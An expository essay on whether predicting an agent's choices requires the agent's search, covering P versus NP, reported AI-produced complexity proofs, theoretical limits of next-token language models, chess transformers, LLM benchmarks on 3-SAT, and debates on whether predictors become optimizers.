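Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the conjecture on 23 November. Aaronson (2026) reports in a blog post, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit size is the exponential of a constant times (ln n)^(4/3). If we ignore the constant, that is n raised to the power (ln n)^(1/3), an exponent that grows without limit. The exponent is 2.4 for a table with a million rows and reaches 10 at about 10^434 rows. The best known method takes about 2^n steps. So here, too, a proof that the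 problem takes more than polynomial computation leaves the actual amount at any given size very uncertain.

Both proofs come with Lean files. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked the company's proof. Anthropic's paper also says that it doesn't settle P versus NP.

### How confident are the experts?

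P versus NP was still open in December 2026. Aaronson writes that the refutation of ETH lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. Tamindir reports that Leslie Goldberg of Oxford said the refutation has no direct bearing on the question. The refutation shows that experts can be wrong about how hard 3-SAT is, but a running time whose exponent is n divided by a slowly growing number is still far from polynomial.

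The experts disagree much more about when a proof might arrive. In early December Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or from machines. He compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen cooperate to reach the moon. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away.

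Fortnow's main reason is that a proof has to rule out every possible fast method, and the only general way to handle an arbitrary method is to imitate it. Baker, Gill and Solovay used oracles to show that imitation alone can't settle the question. A reader of Computational Complexity objected that Turing had also ruled out infinitely many methods, with a short proof that no program can tell whether any given program will halt. Another replied that Turing's result is much easier to prove because it puts no limit on running time.

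A more serious challenge comes from the November proofs, which end with a form of *diagonalization*, the trick the program Contrary uses to refute its forecaster. Aaronson says he doesn't yet know how they avoid the algebraic counterpart of the oracle problem. Once someone works that out, it will be easier to judge whether the technique could work on P versus NP.

Some of Fortnow's evidence is also out of date. In June he complained that he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of a very simple fact about P. By October OpenAI had a Lean proof about the running time of a counting method. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on what AI systems can't do, though it doesn't show that a proof of P ≠ NP is close.

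### Four possible worlds

The consequences for the colleague in the loading bay depend on which of four worlds she lives in. The running times below are invented examples, one for each world, for solving a 3-SAT formula with n variables.

| World | Example of a running time | n = 300 | n = 3,000 | n = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = NP, practical method | 1,000 × n³ | 10^10 | 10^13 | 10^16 |
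| P = NP, unusable method | n^100 | 10^248 | 10^348 | 10^448 |
| P ≠ NP, exponential cost | 1.3^n | 10^34 | 10^342 | 10^3,418 |
| P ≠ NP, less than exponential cost | n^(log₂ n) | 10^20 | 10^40 | 10^67 |

If P equals NP and there is a practical method for solving 3-SAT, then for any goal with a fast checker, the colleague can quickly find an answer that meets it. She can also find the shortest route, because the method would let her check whether a route within any given length exists. The lower limit on prediction still holds, but it is too low to matter.

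Even then she couldn't predict everything. If eight solutions would do and the planner picks one with equal probability, she is still right at most one time in eight. Generalized chess would still be out of reach, because its difficulty has been proven. And P = NP isn't known to make PSPACE easy, so it might still be hard to predict which optimal load the simplex method will reach. Fortnow says he would prefer this world, because it would let people optimize everything and help them cure diseases. It would also break most of the cryptography in use, and Gasarch doubts the transition would go smoothly.

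Fortnow also allows that P may equal NP but the method may be too slow to use. If P equals NP, Levin's universal search already solves every solvable formula in polynomial time, but its enormous constant factor makes it useless in practice. The colleague would then have a proof that prediction is easy in principle but would still have to guess.

In the third world, ETH is true. The time needed for a perfect prediction then grows by at least some fixed percentage with each added variable, so a faster computer can handle only a few more variables. The argument about predictors is strongest in this world, but if the October proofs are right, we don't live in it, at least where 3-SAT is concerned.

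The fourth world covers every running time between polynomial and exponential. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, the worst-case running time is so close to exponential that the colleague won't notice the difference at any size she deals with. But P ≠ NP is also compatible with a running time like n^(log₂ n), in which case she could predict the solution of any 300-variable formula that has exactly one solution.

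All these worlds concern the hardest formulas of each size, and typical ones can be much easier. Williams, in an interview quoted by Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, points out that people solve satisfiability problems all the time, for example to verify that a design is correct. If the agent's instances are easy, the predictor's are easy too, whether or not P equals NP.

### Checking a product of matrices

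Even if P equals NP, checking can take less computation than finding. P = NP would guarantee a polynomial-time method for finding whatever we can check in polynomial time, but one polynomial can be much larger than another. For example, polynomial-time methods exist both for multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) and for checking the product.

Each entry of the product of two n × n matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B, which takes n multiplications, so the schoolbook method takes n³ in total. Suppose an agent claims that a matrix C is the product. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that one can check this claim without multiplying A by B. We pick a random list r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times r. Each of these three products of a matrix and a list takes n² multiplications, so the test takes only 3n².

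Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent's answer, C, has 51 as its last entry. If r is (0, 1), then B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times r is (22, 51), so the test catches the mistake. The test also catches the mistake with r = (1, 1), but not with (1, 0) or (0, 0).

The test catches any wrong matrix at least half the time. Each wrong entry is multiplied by one of the random digits in r. Once the other digits are fixed, changing that digit changes the difference between the two results, so at most one of its two values can make the results agree. If we draw the numbers in r from a million possible values instead of two, then by the same argument a wrong matrix passes at most one time in a million.

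A predictor can't save computation in this way. There is only one correct product, so the goal determines the answer, but she has to multiply to find it. Another recent claim concerns how much work that takes. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that OpenAI published a method in October whose exponent comes as close as one likes to 9/4 (2.25), and a proof in November that no method has a lower one. The best earlier method had an exponent of about 2.37, and the only proven lower bound was 2, because the product has n² entries.

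If we ignore constants, multiplying takes ten times as many operations as checking for n = 10,000 (n^2.25 is 10^9 and n² is 10^8), and about 32 times as many for a million rows. The proven gap is smaller once we include the constants. For n = 10,000, OpenAI's minimum is half of n^2.25, or 5 × 10^8 multiplications and divisions, and one run of the test takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications. The practical gap is larger, because the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications.

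*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide and that nobody has announced an independent check. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun also claims that the true exponent is 2, in which case the gap might almost vanish. The claimed minimum applies to methods that use only exact arithmetic on the entries, but a computer can also work on the individual digits. The time hierarchy theorem has no such restrictions and shows that P contains increasingly hard problems, but it doesn't establish how hard matrix multiplication is.

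### Searching with a quantum computer

The lower limit for boxes with no clues doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, but it does assume that each look reveals the contents of one box. A quantum computer can make a single query that involves all the boxes, and Lov Grover showed in 1996 how to use such queries to speed up the search.

The computer gives each box a number called an *amplitude*, and the chance of ending up with a box is the square of its amplitude. With four boxes, each amplitude starts at 1/2, so each box has a chance of 1/4. A quantum look reverses the sign of the prize box's amplitude, making it −1/2, so the average of the four amplitudes becomes 1/4. The computer then moves each amplitude to the same distance on the other side of the average. The three empty boxes go from 1/2 to 0, and the prize box goes from −1/2 to 1. After one look, the computer names the right box with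 certainty, whereas an ordinary predictor with one look is right half the time.

With N boxes the computer repeats these two steps about 0.785 × √N times, which is 785 looks for a million boxes. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that every quantum method needs a number of looks at least proportional to √N. Their proof, like the one for ordinary computers, relies on no unproven assumption.

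Trying all assignments of the formula with 300 variables in this way would take about 10^45 checks. At a billion billion checks a second, that is nearly three billion times the age of the universe. Ordinary methods that use the formula's structure need only about 10^34 steps. Grover's technique can speed up some of those methods too, but it only halves the exponent. Aaronson warns in the header of his blog that quantum computers don't solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel.

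Nobody has proved that a quantum computer can't solve 3-SAT quickly, since a formula has structure that the boxes lack. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method for factoring that exploits such structure and runs in polynomial time on a quantum computer.

The predictor therefore needs at least as much time as the search takes on her own kind of machine. An agent with an ordinary computer opens about half a million of the million boxes on average before it finds the prize. A predictor with a quantum computer could identify the same box with near certainty after 785 looks.

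## Can a trained language model predict solutions without searching for them?

The colleague in the loading bay starts work when she sees the map. A language model does most of its computing during training, so it might be able to do its searching before it sees a problem.

Most language models are *next-token predictors*. Given the text so far, such a model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, which are numbers that training adjusts to lower the log loss on a large collection of documents. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

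Some documents state a problem and then give a solution. To predict them well, a model has to get from the problem to the solution, and it has only a limited amount of computation for each token.

### The first digit of the answer

Suppose a document contains the seven-condition formula followed by one of its two solutions, 1010 or 0111, where the digits give the values of w, x, y and z, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If writers give each solution half the time, the best prediction for the first digit is 1/2 for each value. That digit determines the other three, so the best possible loss is 1 bit. A model that predicts 1/2 for each value at every digit has a loss of 4 bits.

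A small change to the formula puts the whole difficulty into predicting the first digit. We add a new variable p, write "or not-p" at the end of every condition, and put p's digit first in the answer. If p is false, every condition holds, so all 16 choices for the other variables are solutions. If p is true, only the original two solutions work. If writers choose among the 18 solutions with equal probability, the answer starts with 1 with probability 2/18, or 1/9. If the original formula had no solution, that probability would be 0. So anyone who can compute this probability can tell whether the original formula has a solution, and can also count its solutions, because with s of them the probability is s/(s + 16).

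*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) uses a device of this kind to prove that ordinary next-token predictors can't fit some very simple text sources. Each document in its source is a formula followed by an assignment that solves it. The probability of a whole document is easy to compute, apart from a constant factor, by checking the assignment and counting the symbols. The probability of the next digit of the assignment is hard to compute because it depends on all the solutions that begin with the digits so far. The theorem covers every model that computes each next-token probability in polynomial time and whose number of weights grows at most polynomially with text length.

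Approximation doesn't help. For some sources, no such model gets the probabilities right to within a factor of two, or a thousand, or any other constant, even if it uses random numbers. Nor can an engineer rely on the model's probabilities to separate right answers from wrong ones, although a checker does this easily. (Lin and colleagues point out that a model that only scores finished texts escapes the limit, since a checker is itself such a model. But it is hard to generate text with one.)

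### Weights as stored advice

The theorem of Lin and colleagues holds no matter how much data and computation go into training, and would hold even if someone who knew the answer to every question had picked the weights.

Complexity theorists call this kind of help *advice*. An advice string can take any amount of work to find, but the same string has to serve every input of a given length. *P/poly* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if, for each input length, it gets an advice string of at most polynomial length. The weights of a trained model are advice in this sense. (So were the lists of formulas in the proof about conventions for choosing a solution.)

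Lin and colleagues assume that some problem in NP is outside P/poly. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because every problem in P is in P/poly with no advice. The main reason to believe it is that, as Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980, the polynomial hierarchy would otherwise collapse to its second level, just above NP.

The proof turns a question of the form "for every … there is …" into one of the form "there is … for every …". Suppose we want to know whether, for every choice of w and x, some values of y and z make a formula true. If short advice for solving formulas existed, we could ask instead whether there is an advice string with which a fast program finds such values for every choice of w and x, with a checker testing each answer. If the answer to the original question is yes, good advice makes the program succeed every time. If it is no, some choice of w and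 x has no such values, and the checker rejects whatever the program produces there, regardless of the advice. The two questions therefore always have the same answer. The two forms would then be interchangeable, so the higher levels of the hierarchy, which alternate "for every" and "there is" more often, would add nothing new.

The October methods for 3-SAT don't threaten this assumption, because their running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

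A model with exponentially many weights could store the right probabilities for every text up to a given length and look them up. Real models are far too small for this. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits, enough to store the solutions of about 50 billion formulas with 300 variables, a tiny fraction of such formulas.

The theorem doesn't show where a particular model will fail. If the weights grow only polynomially, the model must fail at some length, but that length could be far beyond anything people write. The theorem is also about the worst case, and Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most sources with easily checked documents cause the same problem.

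Training can, however, do in advance the work that is the same for every instance. Levin's universal search looks for a good program from scratch each time, which is why its running time includes the factor 2^l. Training can search for the program once and store it in the weights. The model must still run the program on each new formula, and the theorem limits what this can achieve in polynomial time.

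### Training a model to avoid wrong answers

Another approach is to take a model that often writes wrong solutions and train it to match the distribution of its own texts that pass a checker. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, proved that this is impossible in general if P ≠ NP. In their proof, the original model writes an instance of an NP-hard problem followed by a candidate solution, and the checker tests the candidate. A fast next-token predictor that matched the filtered texts exactly would reveal whether any given instance has a solution. The weaker assumption P ≠ NP is enough here because their model has one fixed set of weights and gets no new advice for each length.

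Blocking bad tokens as they come up doesn't solve the problem either. The four-condition formula has eight solutions, and w is true in two of them. If the original model makes each variable true or false with equal probability, a quarter of the filtered texts start with w true. But a program that writes the values in order, blocking a value only when it would break a condition, makes w true half the time, because neither value of w breaks a condition by itself. The program can also reach a dead end. If it makes w, x and y all true, the third condition requires z to be true and the fourth requires z to be false.

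Kim and colleagues therefore recommend training the model to get as close as it can, then drawing answers from it until one passes the checker. They show that if the model's log loss on the filtered texts is D bits above the lowest possible, each draw passes with probability at least 2^(−D). On the seven-condition formula, coin tosses have a loss of 4 bits and the best predictor has a loss of 1, so D is 3, and one draw in eight does pass. Each one-bit reduction in log loss halves the guarantee's upper limit on the expected number of draws.

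Properties of a whole text can be hard to compute even when each next token is easy to compute. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) describe a model that writes random digits and then checks whether they solve a formula. For the seven-condition formula, it would write four digits and stop if they are a solution. Otherwise, it would add one of two extra symbols, with equal probability, and then stop. Each solution has probability 1/16 as a finished text, and every other finished text has probability 1/32. So anyone who could always find the most probable text of such a model could solve every formula that has a solution. Pachet and Roy suggest that similar difficulties explain why a language model often misses by one when asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables.

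### When the writer starts with the answer

A writer who chooses the solution first doesn't have to solve anything. She can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 × 97." A reader who stops at the word "are" has to factor 8633 to know what comes next. (The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used prime factors to make a similar point about predicting text.)

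Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, turn this example into a formal result. Their source produces sentences of this form with two random primes of a given length. They assume that for long enough primes, every polynomial-time method factors the product at most 1% of the time, a common kind of assumption in cryptography. A fast program can generate the sentences with exactly the right probabilities by drawing random numbers until it has two primes and then multiplying them. But for long enough primes, the texts of any ordinary next-token predictor differ from the real ones by at least 0.99, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the largest possible. If a predictor did better, we could factor the product by giving the predictor the beginning of the sentence and reading off the primes.

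Someone can also write a formula by picking an assignment first, drawing conditions at random and keeping those that the assignment satisfies. The resulting conditions contain clues to the assignment. There are eight ways to place "not" on three given variables, and the assignment satisfies seven of them. Each variable's part is true in four of those seven, so a variable that is true in the hidden solution appears without "not" about 57% of the time. With 300 variables and 1,275 conditions, each variable appears about 13 times. Guessing that a variable is true when it appears mostly without "not" is right about 70% of the time. This doesn't solve the formula, but a predictor that uses these counts well can cut its loss on the solution from 300 bits to about 250 without reasoning about the conditions. Nobody knows of a comparable clue for products of large primes.

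The same gap shows up in file compression. A compressor can store the sentence about 8633 as just 89 and 97, and multiply them when it unpacks the file. Storing two 512-bit primes this way takes about 1,000 bits. A next-token predictor that can't factor has a loss of about 1,000 bits on the product, whose digits are effectively random to it, and then hundreds more on the primes.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that predicting and compressing are equivalent if the compressor preserves order, meaning that texts in dictionary order have codes in dictionary order. Any fast next-token predictor can be turned into such a compressor that is at most 2 bits worse on average, and any fast compressor of this kind can be turned into a predictor that is no worse.

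We can turn the compressor into a predictor because texts with the same beginning are next to each other in dictionary order, and so are their codes. A search by repeated halving quickly finds the two ends of this block of codes, and the block's share of all possible codes gives the probability of that beginning. The probability of a particular next token is the share for the beginning with that token added, divided by the share for the beginning alone.

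The compressor that stores the primes doesn't preserve order. For example, 71 × 73 = 5183 comes before 61 × 97 = 5917 when sorted by product, but after it when sorted by first prime. Texts whose products begin with the same digits therefore have scattered codes, which the halving method can't measure.

Mazor and colleagues show that such cases are unavoidable if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. If one-way functions exist, a fast program can generate text that a fast compressor can shrink to the lowest possible average length, but on which every fast next-token predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the text's length. If not even a slightly weaker kind of one-way function exists, any good fast compressor can be turned into a nearly equally good predictor.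 One-way functions require P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is enough.

### What failing to search costs in training

How much does a model lose by being unable to factor? About one 512-bit number in 355 is prime, so there are about 2^502 primes of that size. A model that sees the product of two of them and can't factor it therefore loses about 500 bits on the first prime. The second prime costs it almost nothing, since it only has to divide. (Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that the first half of a prime factor's digits is enough to compute the rest quickly, so a model that could use his method would lose only about half as much.)

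If one document in a million contains such a pair, the average loss from these pairs is 0.0005 bits per document. If the model's total loss on an average document is 2,500 bits, the pairs account for two ten-millionths of it. Slightly better guesses about common words could easily reduce the loss by as much.

Reducing the loss on these documents would also take far more computation than it is worth. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit product of two primes, then a record, using about 2,700 years of processor time. The product here has about 1,024 bits, which makes it much harder to factor, and the model would have to factor it between one token and the next. Training therefore provides little incentive to factor large numbers, and there is no known way for it to produce a model that can. A model can come very close to the lowest possible average loss and still fail on every document of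 this kind.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem seems at first to contradict this. It concerns *recurrent networks*, which read a text token by token and keep a working memory. They prove that training such a network to the lowest loss for its size, and trying a slightly larger one to see whether the loss still falls much, usually gives a model whose output can't be told apart from the training documents by any small checker that looks at up to k tokens at a time. A checker for 3-SAT is small, so the model would have to write valid solutions.

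The network's size grows only polynomially with k, but the proof allows its running time to grow faster than exponentially with k. In the proof, if a checker could detect the model's errors, a somewhat larger network could use that checker to lower its loss. The larger network would search exhaustively through all strings of k tokens and reduce the probability of those the checker rejects. So low loss guarantees correct solutions only if the network has time to search for them.

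### Chess without looking ahead

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tests how far training can replace search during a chess game. The researchers trained *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. Stockfish evaluates a move by searching through possible continuations.

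The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a move is to win, which would have taken about 8,864 days on a single machine. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, takes a position and a move and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls in. To play, it scores every legal move once and picks the one with the best score.

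Against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required a whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it can't have remembered the answers. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs:

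| Program | Looks ahead while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

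Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, gained 440 rating points from searching ahead during games. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 440 points below an opponent scores about 7 points in 100 games. Training had therefore stored a lot of chess knowledge in the network, but searching still made a large difference.

The measure closest to predicting an agent's answer is how often a network chose the same move as Stockfish. In a comparison of much smaller networks, with 9 million weights, the best versions matched Stockfish about 63% of the time. Some of the mismatches may not have been mistakes, because when Stockfish rated several moves equally, the researchers arbitrarily picked one as its choice.

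Stockfish chose some of the moves in the Lichess games that gave the network its grandmaster rating. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, and in winning positions it sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network gave its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

"Without search" here means that no separate procedure looks ahead. The network still computes an answer from the position, which counts as search in the broad sense, and it may look ahead internally. With the same number of weights, networks with 16 layers solved 81.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 54.7% for networks with two layers. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer may learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers.

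*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) went further with a transformer designed for playing strength. In one example, the largest network finds the only move that saves the game and correctly rates the position as a draw. According to Ruoss and colleagues, networks of this design beat theirs at a comparable size and with less computation.

These results don't test the theorem of Lin and colleagues, which is about how the number of weights has to grow as inputs get longer. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so a chess network needs advice for only one input size.

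### Writing out the search

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can do more computation for an answer by writing more before giving it. *Reasoning models* do this routinely. On the seven-condition formula, a model could write out what follows from making w false, one value at a time, and then answer 0111. Working out each value requires looking at only one or two conditions, and the last step is to copy the results. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) summarizes earlier theoretical work as showing that transformers that answer at once can compute only a limited range of functions, and that enough intermediate steps widen that range.

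A language model's working has to come before its answer. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text after the visible text adds nothing to what a next-token predictor can express. The predictor can express much more if the hidden text comes first. For example, a model could write a solution in hidden text and then a visible formula that fits it, just as the writer picked her primes first.

But this only helps a model that makes up its own formula. If someone else supplies the formula, the model has to work out a solution. If its working has at most polynomial length, the whole computation takes polynomial time, so the assumption about P/poly still rules out solving every formula. For the hardest formulas, the working would have to grow at least as fast as the search time.

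Several researchers have tested models on random formulas. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason* (2025) explains that these formulas are useful because they contain no clues from a familiar subject and because the number of conditions per variable controls their difficulty. At about 4.267 conditions per variable, a large random formula is as likely to have a solution as not. With fewer conditions it almost always has one, and with more it almost never does. Ordinary solvers do the most work near this point.

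In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 language models on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. In the first test, which used formulas with 75 variables, most models classified nearly every formula as solvable, so they looked almost perfect when there were few conditions and almost useless when there were many. The researchers also asked the models to report how many guesses they had made. An ordinary solver's count peaks near 4.26 conditions per variable, but the models' reported counts had no such peak.

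Zhang and colleagues paired formulas to remove the advantage of always answering yes. They started with a formula that had no solution and made one small change that gave it one, such as removing a "not" from one variable. A model scored a point only if it was right about both formulas in a pair. Always answering yes gets half the individual answers right but earns no points, and tossing a coin for each formula earns about a quarter of the points.

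The models did well with five or ten variables, but most scored below 0.2 from 25 variables on. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50. Only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished before the time limit, so the 0.35 must cover only the finished runs. If unfinished runs counted as wrong, the score could be at most about 0.2. The finished runs may also have been the easier ones, and 0.35 is still not far above the 0.25 for coin tosses.

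Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with two-part conditions, for which a fast method exists, to check whether the models have trouble reading long formulas even when they don't need to search. GPT-5 did well up to 50 variables, so the length of the formulas doesn't explain its drop on 3-SAT. Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic, did badly even on the two-part formulas and missed most of those without a solution, so its failures on 3-SAT aren't good evidence about how hard the search is.

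The researchers also translated formulas into two other problems: choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point, and packing blocks into a space. Most models gave the same verdict on the translated problem as on the original formula more than 80% of the time, so their limits don't seem to depend much on how the problem is written.

The sizes at which these models failed will probably soon be out of date, since newer models can write longer and better reasoning. These sizes are also small for ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues used MiniSat, a free solver, to check which formulas had solutions, including those with 140 variables. A model that can run programs could pass a formula to MiniSat and copy out the answer.

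## Must an accurate predictor of agents become an optimizer itself?

A language model that passes a formula to MiniSat leaves the search to another program. A model that has to answer by itself can name a solution only if its own computation produces one. This suggests that training a model to predict people well enough might turn it into an *optimizer*, a system that searches among possible answers or actions for ones that score well on some objective. The argument has four steps:

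1. Much text, like much behaviour, comes from agents that pursue goals.
2. A predictor can't get from an agent's goal to its answers without a search.
3. Training changes a predictor in whatever ways make it more accurate.
4. So enough training produces a predictor that searches for good answers, which is an optimizer.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a cautious version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They wrote that people often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization. It could then reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. They listed the need to model people as one of several task features that make a system more likely to become an optimizer.

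### Harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models.) One of his examples is the list of products and their prime factors, which is easy to write and hard to predict. Another uses a *hash function*, which quickly turns any text into a short code. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code except by guessing. A writer can choose a phrase, compute its code and write the code before the phrase, but a reader must break the function to predict the phrase from the code.

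Yudkowsky also points out that predicting people's mistakes is different from making them. Suppose a pupil multiplying 17 × 24 forgets to carry the 2 from 7 × 4. She gets 48 instead of 68 for 17 × 4, adds 340, and writes 388 instead of 408. To predict 388, you need to know both how multiplication works and where this pupil goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play a character's errors without being error-prone herself. He adds that people may spend hours on a text, whereas GPT-4 has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps, perhaps 200.

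He concludes that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed in a comment that predicting text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but he rejected the reasoning. Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and nobody could do that perfectly either. He argued that people and GPTs differ in which data they predict and how much computation they have. Both have limited resources and must economize, and we can infer very little from the task alone about what a system will end up doing. For example, we can't infer much about people's abilities from the fact that they try to predict winning lottery numbers.

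Kulveit applied the same reasoning to mistakes. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produces it. A system can predict the pupil's wrong answer by multiplying without the carry, which takes no more work than it took her. Random slips are as hard to predict as lottery numbers, so a system with limited computation wouldn't use much of it on them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering people who think a model can't learn abilities beyond those of the people whose text it imitates. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong, but still saw no sensible way to rank the two tasks, since a human couldn't predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 couldn't be a human. He noted that his phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could remember, but that this doesn't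 put it above people in general.

A later reviewer of the post complained that its title is a claim about what GPTs are, while its examples concern only the task they are trained on. The four-step argument has the same gap. A low loss would require certain abilities, but that doesn't mean training will produce them.

The same reviewer called the question academic by 2024, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. They also train them on model-written text and human ratings. If a developer rewards answers that pass a checker, searching helps the model directly, so we no longer need the argument about predicting agents to explain why a model might search.

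### How low does the loss have to go?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that it means little to call a task hard without saying how well the model has to do it. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. To play perfectly you would have to break the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if we train a player and it wins a third of its games, the difficulty of perfect play tells us nothing about that player, which could be choosing at random. (The encryption has to mix in random digits. Otherwise you could encrypt each of the three moves with the same public key and see which one matches.)

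The game also shows why training might never produce a player that breaks the code. A player that is halfway to breaking it wins only as often as one that ignores the message, so small improvements in code-breaking bring no reward. By contrast, a chess player that looks one move further ahead wins more games straight away.

Another commenter, who signs as Ward A, observed that the training loss counts every piece of text equally, while people care about a tiny part of it. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives just as much weight to predicting "capital" after "the". So although much text comes from agents with goals, predicting most of its words takes no search, and the few words that do require search have little weight in training.

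Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. For example, to forecast how a news story will turn out, we can ask the model for the outcome directly, or ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people wrote down.

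By writing out steps as people do, a model can carry out a search that it couldn't do within a single prediction. Christiano expects that a near-perfect predictor would have almost no use for copying people's steps. But he also expects AI to transform the world well before models predict that well, so he considers the balance between copying steps and searching within a single prediction an empirical question.

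### Games that begin with the result

A commenter called titotal thought that predicting people would limit a model to human skill. titotal imagined a very advanced GPT trained on every human chess game, excluding any that involved computers. The model would learn to predict Magnus Carlsen's move in a given position, which takes a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would still play human chess, and titotal expected Stockfish to beat it easily.

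Tom Shlomi replied that this depends on the order of the text. If every document reported events in the order they happened, a predictor couldn't do better than the process it predicts. But texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the chess documents began with a heading such as "This is a game White wins", a good enough predictor would produce moves that tend to go with winning, and Shlomi thought this could lead to superhuman play. That seems too optimistic, since White also wins many human games because Black blunders. A perfect predictor would infer from the heading both that White plays well and that Black plays badly.

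His other example is a document that gives a logic circuit's output before its inputs. A circuit can test whether an assignment solves a formula. If the text begins "this assignment passes the test", a perfect predictor has to continue with a solution, even if the writer never searched for one. The writer could have picked an assignment at random, tested it and reported the result first.

But a random assignment has almost no chance of solving a 300-variable formula with a single solution, so in practice documents written this way would never include a success. A model could reach the lowest possible loss on such a collection without being able to solve any large formula. Shlomi thought that no real GPT would learn to solve them, but he attributed this to the limits of training and of the networks, not to the loss.

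### Does predicting a smarter agent make you as smart?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a *superintelligence*, a system smarter than any person, will do, even if they know its goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions. That person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition.

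The argument's weak step is the inference that anything that makes the same decisions as a system must be as smart as the system. A child can predict the play of even the strongest chess engine when that engine is set to resign on its first move. The step works only if the system's decisions succeed where people's would fail. The argument then resembles the earlier theorem that a perfect predictor of an agent that solves every formula is itself a solver.

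The theorem measures ability by running time, which Yampolskiy's proof leaves out. The reader who suggested working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, in a comment under Arbital's entry, thought this showed a problem with the word "smarter". If speed doesn't count, we are as good as Deep Blue, because we can do anything it does, only more slowly. Otherwise, the principle that we can't predict it needs a time limit.

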